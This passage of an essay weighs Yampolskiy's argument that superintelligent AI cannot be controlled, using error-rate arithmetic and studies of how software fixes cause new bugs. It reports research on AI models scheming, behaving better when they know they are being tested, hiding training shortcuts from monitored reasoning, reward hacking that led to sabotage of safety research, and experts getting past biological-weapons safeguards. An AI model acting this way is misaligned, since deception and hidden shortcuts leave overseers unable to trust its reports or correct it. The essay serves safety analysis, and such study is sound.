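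This reply saves the thesis about control, but it concedes that people could be safe without understanding the machine. Yampolskiy says so himself: "Loss of control to AI doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". Somebody who cares mainly about survival could accept that control is impossible and still hope for a good outcome. That hope would be risky because parents evolved to love their children, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence care about people in the same way.

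### A billion decisions a minute

Perry also asked whether very high confidence in a system might be enough. Yampolskiy replied that a system making a billion decisions a minute would certainly fail on its first day, even if nearly all its decisions were safe. At 99.99% accuracy, it would make 100,000 errors a minute.

Over a century, or about 5.3 × 10⁷ minutes, the system would make about 5.3 × 10¹⁶ decisions. Its error rate would have to be below about 2 in 10¹⁷ for the expected number of errors to be less than one. At that rate, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one error. Reducing the chance to 1% would take a rate of about 2 in 10¹⁹.

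Testing alone could hardly establish such rates. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 2 in 10¹⁷, people would have to watch the system run without an error for about three centuries, or 300 copies for a year. Yampolskiy is right that ordinary software testing falls far short of this.

The calculation makes two unlikely assumptions, that every decision has the same chance of error and that every error is fatal. A computer processor carries out billions of operations a second, and almost none of them could kill anybody. If only one error in a billion were fatal, the acceptable error rate would rise to about one in 50 million. People might also notice an error and undo it before it becomes fatal, and Yampolskiy's own standard for control includes an "undo button". But the error rate could rise sharply in an unfamiliar situation or under attack, so the true requirement might be stricter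 than the calculated one.

Brcic and Yampolskiy write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and then ask how much is enough. They compare the question to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however small. No theorem can determine how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Yampolskiy's answer is none, and many people would agree with him, but this judgement about what is worth risking doesn't prove that control is impossible.

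### From more research to a permanent ban

In 2020 Yampolskiy wrote that his results were no excuse to give up, and he asked for more people and funding for safety research. He also wanted people to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some types of AI. He suggested studying collections of powerful narrow AIs as an alternative to a single all-powerful system, since they might be easier to control.

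By March 2021 he was less sure about the funding. He told Perry that if the problem has no solution, people should act very differently from researchers who ask for "another billion dollars in research grants". He suggested postponing some technologies, perhaps for five years, though he doubted that anyone could stop research without "completely suppressing civilization". He asked whether anybody would have built nuclear weapons knowing that they would definitely set the atmosphere on fire. Disaster is certain in that comparison, whereas his arguments show at most that nobody can guarantee safety.

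In September 2026, on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence that would still allow narrow AI. Somebody who doesn't believe the impossibility thesis could still support a ban until people learn how to control such a machine. To justify a permanent ban, Yampolskiy needs the stronger claim that nobody ever will.

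## What the record of fixes shows

Yampolskiy predicted in 2020 that every future safety mechanism would eventually fail. In *On Controllability of AI* he adds that each one "will have an irreparable flaw". Developers have built many safety mechanisms since then, so it should be possible to test both claims.

The prediction has no deadline, so no period of success, however long, could show that Yampolskiy was wrong. If a safeguard works for ten years, he can answer that it will fail in the eleventh. The paper quotes a rule of his to that effect: "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." He also doesn't say how bad a failure has to be. A filter that lets through one dangerous request in a trillion would count in his favour because it isn't perfect.

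The claim about irreparable flaws has the opposite weakness. Failure to repair a flaw so far can't show that it is irreparable, because somebody may still repair it. If somebody does, Yampolskiy can say that a different flaw is the irreparable one. He writes that the only way to disprove his findings definitively is to prove mathematically that AI safety is at least theoretically possible, and he puts the burden of proof on people who think it is.

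Safeguard failures are also weak evidence for Yampolskiy's view, because his critics expect them too. An engineer who thinks people will one day control a superintelligence would still expect current safeguards to fail sometimes.

One prediction in the paper is easier to check. Quoting his earlier work, Yampolskiy says that AI failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious as AIs become more capable. Researchers could compare this with a list of incidents, but they would have to allow for growing use, because total failures can rise even if AI fails less often per use.

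Researchers could also test a version of the fractal claim by following a set of safety patches for two years, tracing the new problems each one caused, and calculating the branching factor and the relative difficulty. By the formula given earlier, the total work is finite if the product of the two stays below 1. Nobody has done this for AI, but researchers have come close for ordinary software.

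### How often software fixes cause bugs

A programmers' rule of thumb from the 1970s puts the chance that a fix adds a new defect at 20 to 50%. The blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011) quotes a lower figure from the software-quality specialist Capers Jones. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) covers a sample of fixes to Linux, two other open-source operating systems and a commercial one. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) covers only regressions, which are bugs that break something that used to work.

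| Estimate | What counts as a bad fix | Share of fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb from the 1970s | It adds a new defect | 20–50% |
| Jones | It adds a new defect | About 7%, but over 20% in some very complex, badly structured programs |
| Yin and colleagues | It is incorrect and affects users | At least 14.8–24.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | It adds a known regression | About 4% |

These figures measure slightly different things, since an incorrect fix may leave the old bug in place without adding a new one. The 4% figure comes from 60 of 1,542 fixing changes, and it is probably too low because it includes only regressions that somebody reported and traced to their cause. But all the estimates are well below one new defect per fix. Even if half of all fixes added a new defect as hard to fix as the old one, the total work would average only twice that of the first fix.

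The rates also depend on the type of bug and who fixes it. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of fixes for concurrency bugs, which arise when several processes run at once, were incorrect. They also found that 27% of incorrect fixes came from developers who had never touched the files they were changing. A company can reduce that kind of error by assigning fixes to developers who have worked on those files.

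Xiao and colleagues also measured something close to relative difficulty. They searched for chains in which one repair causes a bug and the repair of that bug causes another. In one chain, programmers fixed a crash in Linux's graphics code, but the fix failed to detect the right memory size on a different Intel chip. Correcting that caused a third bug. One developer wrote that he would like to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The chain took 290 days.

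Such chains were usually short. The researchers found 100 of them, many overlapping. If each step from a bug to its fix, or from a fix to the bug it caused, counts as one link, 95 of the chains had three or four links and the longest had six. In 71% of the chains, the first bug was the hardest to fix, so relative difficulty was usually below 1.

Even so, a bug on a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated one, and in one version of Linux the chains accounted for 43.6% of the total time spent fixing regressions. Faulty fixes seem to be concentrated among the hardest bugs, so a low average can understate the trouble they cause.

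Software also offers an example closer to Yampolskiy's claim. In the 1970s Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied successive releases of a large operating system and found that each release affected more of the program than the last. Repairs gradually damaged the program's structure until each fix brought a new problem. The branching factor can therefore rise as a program ages. Programmers can respond by discarding the program and designing a new one, but Yampolskiy writes that people will get only one chance with a self-improving superintelligence.

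A more basic reason to be careful with these figures is that tests are less reliable for confirming a fix in an AI than in ordinary software. A programmer who changes the faulty lines and reruns the old tests can usually trust the result. An AI, like the robot in the maze, may learn something other than what its trainers meant to teach. If it can tell when it is being tested, its bad behaviour may disappear in tests but continue elsewhere.

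### Fixes that make an AI harder to check

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a case of this kind. Scheming means pretending to share the developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for such behaviour, measured covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. They defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task.

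The researchers trained the models o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately to differ from the training tasks. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but a few serious failures remained.

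However, the training also made the models more aware that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' written reasoning, and rarer when they added such thoughts. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

Similar evidence comes from conversations that resemble everyday use of ChatGPT, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. Deception in these conversations fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI warns that the two kinds of test are not directly comparable and says it doesn't fully understand why the drop was smaller, but it names models' awareness of being tested as one possible factor.

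The new problem looks harder than the old one because good tests can reveal covert actions, but tests are less reliable when models know they are being tested. OpenAI had no solution when it published the work, and it expected more capable models to be even more aware of testing.

This example doesn't clearly show a patch creating a weakness, because awareness also rose during ordinary training to make models more capable, which had nothing to do with scheming. The patch apparently added to a problem that would have arisen anyway, so anyone counting branching factors would have to decide how much of the problem to attribute to the patch.

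Google had a similar experience. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly also covered what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to someone who read only the reasoning, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

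Here too the new problem was harder than the original, because a shortcut is much harder to catch when the model doesn't write about it. But this one has a known solution, which is to leave the reasoning out of the penalty. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does so, and OpenAI had urged developers a year earlier to avoid training that makes reasoning less trustworthy. Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't stop the shortcuts, so developers still have to solve the original problem, though it is easier than the new one.

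The two cases together support Yampolskiy more than either does alone. OpenAI could study the effect of test awareness because it could read its models' thoughts. If it had penalised them for writing down suspicious thoughts, it might have lost that evidence. A careless fix for one problem can thus remove a tool needed for another. The work formula leaves this out because it assumes that solving one problem never makes an unrelated one harder.

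### Fixes that gained ground

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score in training. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass when the program didn't work. The model then began to misbehave in ways nobody had taught it, sometimes pretending to have good intentions and sometimes sabotaging safety research.

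The researchers then changed the prompt to tell the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and repeated the training. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against its instructions learns to break rules in general, while a model that has permission to cheat does not.

This result is some evidence against the fractal claim. One failure led to many others, as Yampolskiy would expect, but a small change to a prompt stopped most of them. The researchers didn't need separate patches for sabotage and false intentions because they had found a common cause.

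The fix was incomplete, since the cheating continued and some of the wider misbehaviour remained. The same study includes a patch much more like the ones Yampolskiy describes. When the researchers gave the misbehaving model ordinary safety training based on conversations, it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in tasks where it worked more independently. If they had tested only conversations, they would have thought the problem was solved.

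The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured progress by how long its experts need to get past the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons. In December 2025 it reported that this took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

The institute also said it found weaknesses in every system it tested. Yampolskiy could fairly say he predicted this. But if each patch opened a hole as easy to find as the one it closed, the experts should have needed about 10 minutes both times. Attackers still succeed, but they now must work much harder.

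The comparison shows that safeguards can improve a great deal without being perfect. However, it covers only two models, so it doesn't establish a steady trend, and seven hours is not long for a determined group.

### From many failures to impossibility

After years of work, safety researchers still have no agreed plan for controlling a superintelligence, and they keep finding further difficulties. This is a reason to take impossibility seriously, but not a proof. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely the pattern would be if control were impossible than if it were merely very hard.

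Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that controlling AI is impossible and a 50% chance that it is possible but hard. If control is impossible, she is sure that new problems will keep appearing. If it is possible but hard, she thinks there is an 80% chance that they would still be appearing at this stage. Seeing them should then raise her estimate that control is impossible from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 56%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate that the evidence is weak, because a hard problem looks much like an impossible one while people are still working on it.

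Before 1903, inventors had long failed to build either a powered aeroplane or a perpetual motion machine. People could tell which was possible from physics, not from the number of failures, because the conservation of energy rules out a perpetual motion machine and nothing comparable rules out an aeroplane. For AI, the equivalent of that physical law is the set of impossibility theorems, and they leave open whether people could control a machine designed with safety in mind.

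The number of reported problems also depends on how hard people look, so it can rise even when the number of flaws falls. For example, testers might find and report 10 of a model's 100 flaws, while a larger team finds and reports 20 of the 50 flaws in its successor.

AI safety is a growing field that looks for failures on purpose. OpenAI announced a $500,000 public challenge to find flaws in AI models, including scheming. Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave their model the chance to learn to cheat. Work like this will produce more reports of failure even if the systems are getting safer, and readers who follow the field may get the impression that the failures are endless.

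The count can also be too low, because companies choose what to publish and the count leaves out any shortcuts a model hides, as Google's did.

A better test therefore keeps the amount of searching fixed, as the UK institute roughly does when it times its experts. If patches open weaknesses as quickly as they close them, the time experts need to find the next weakness should stop rising, even as developers add more patches.
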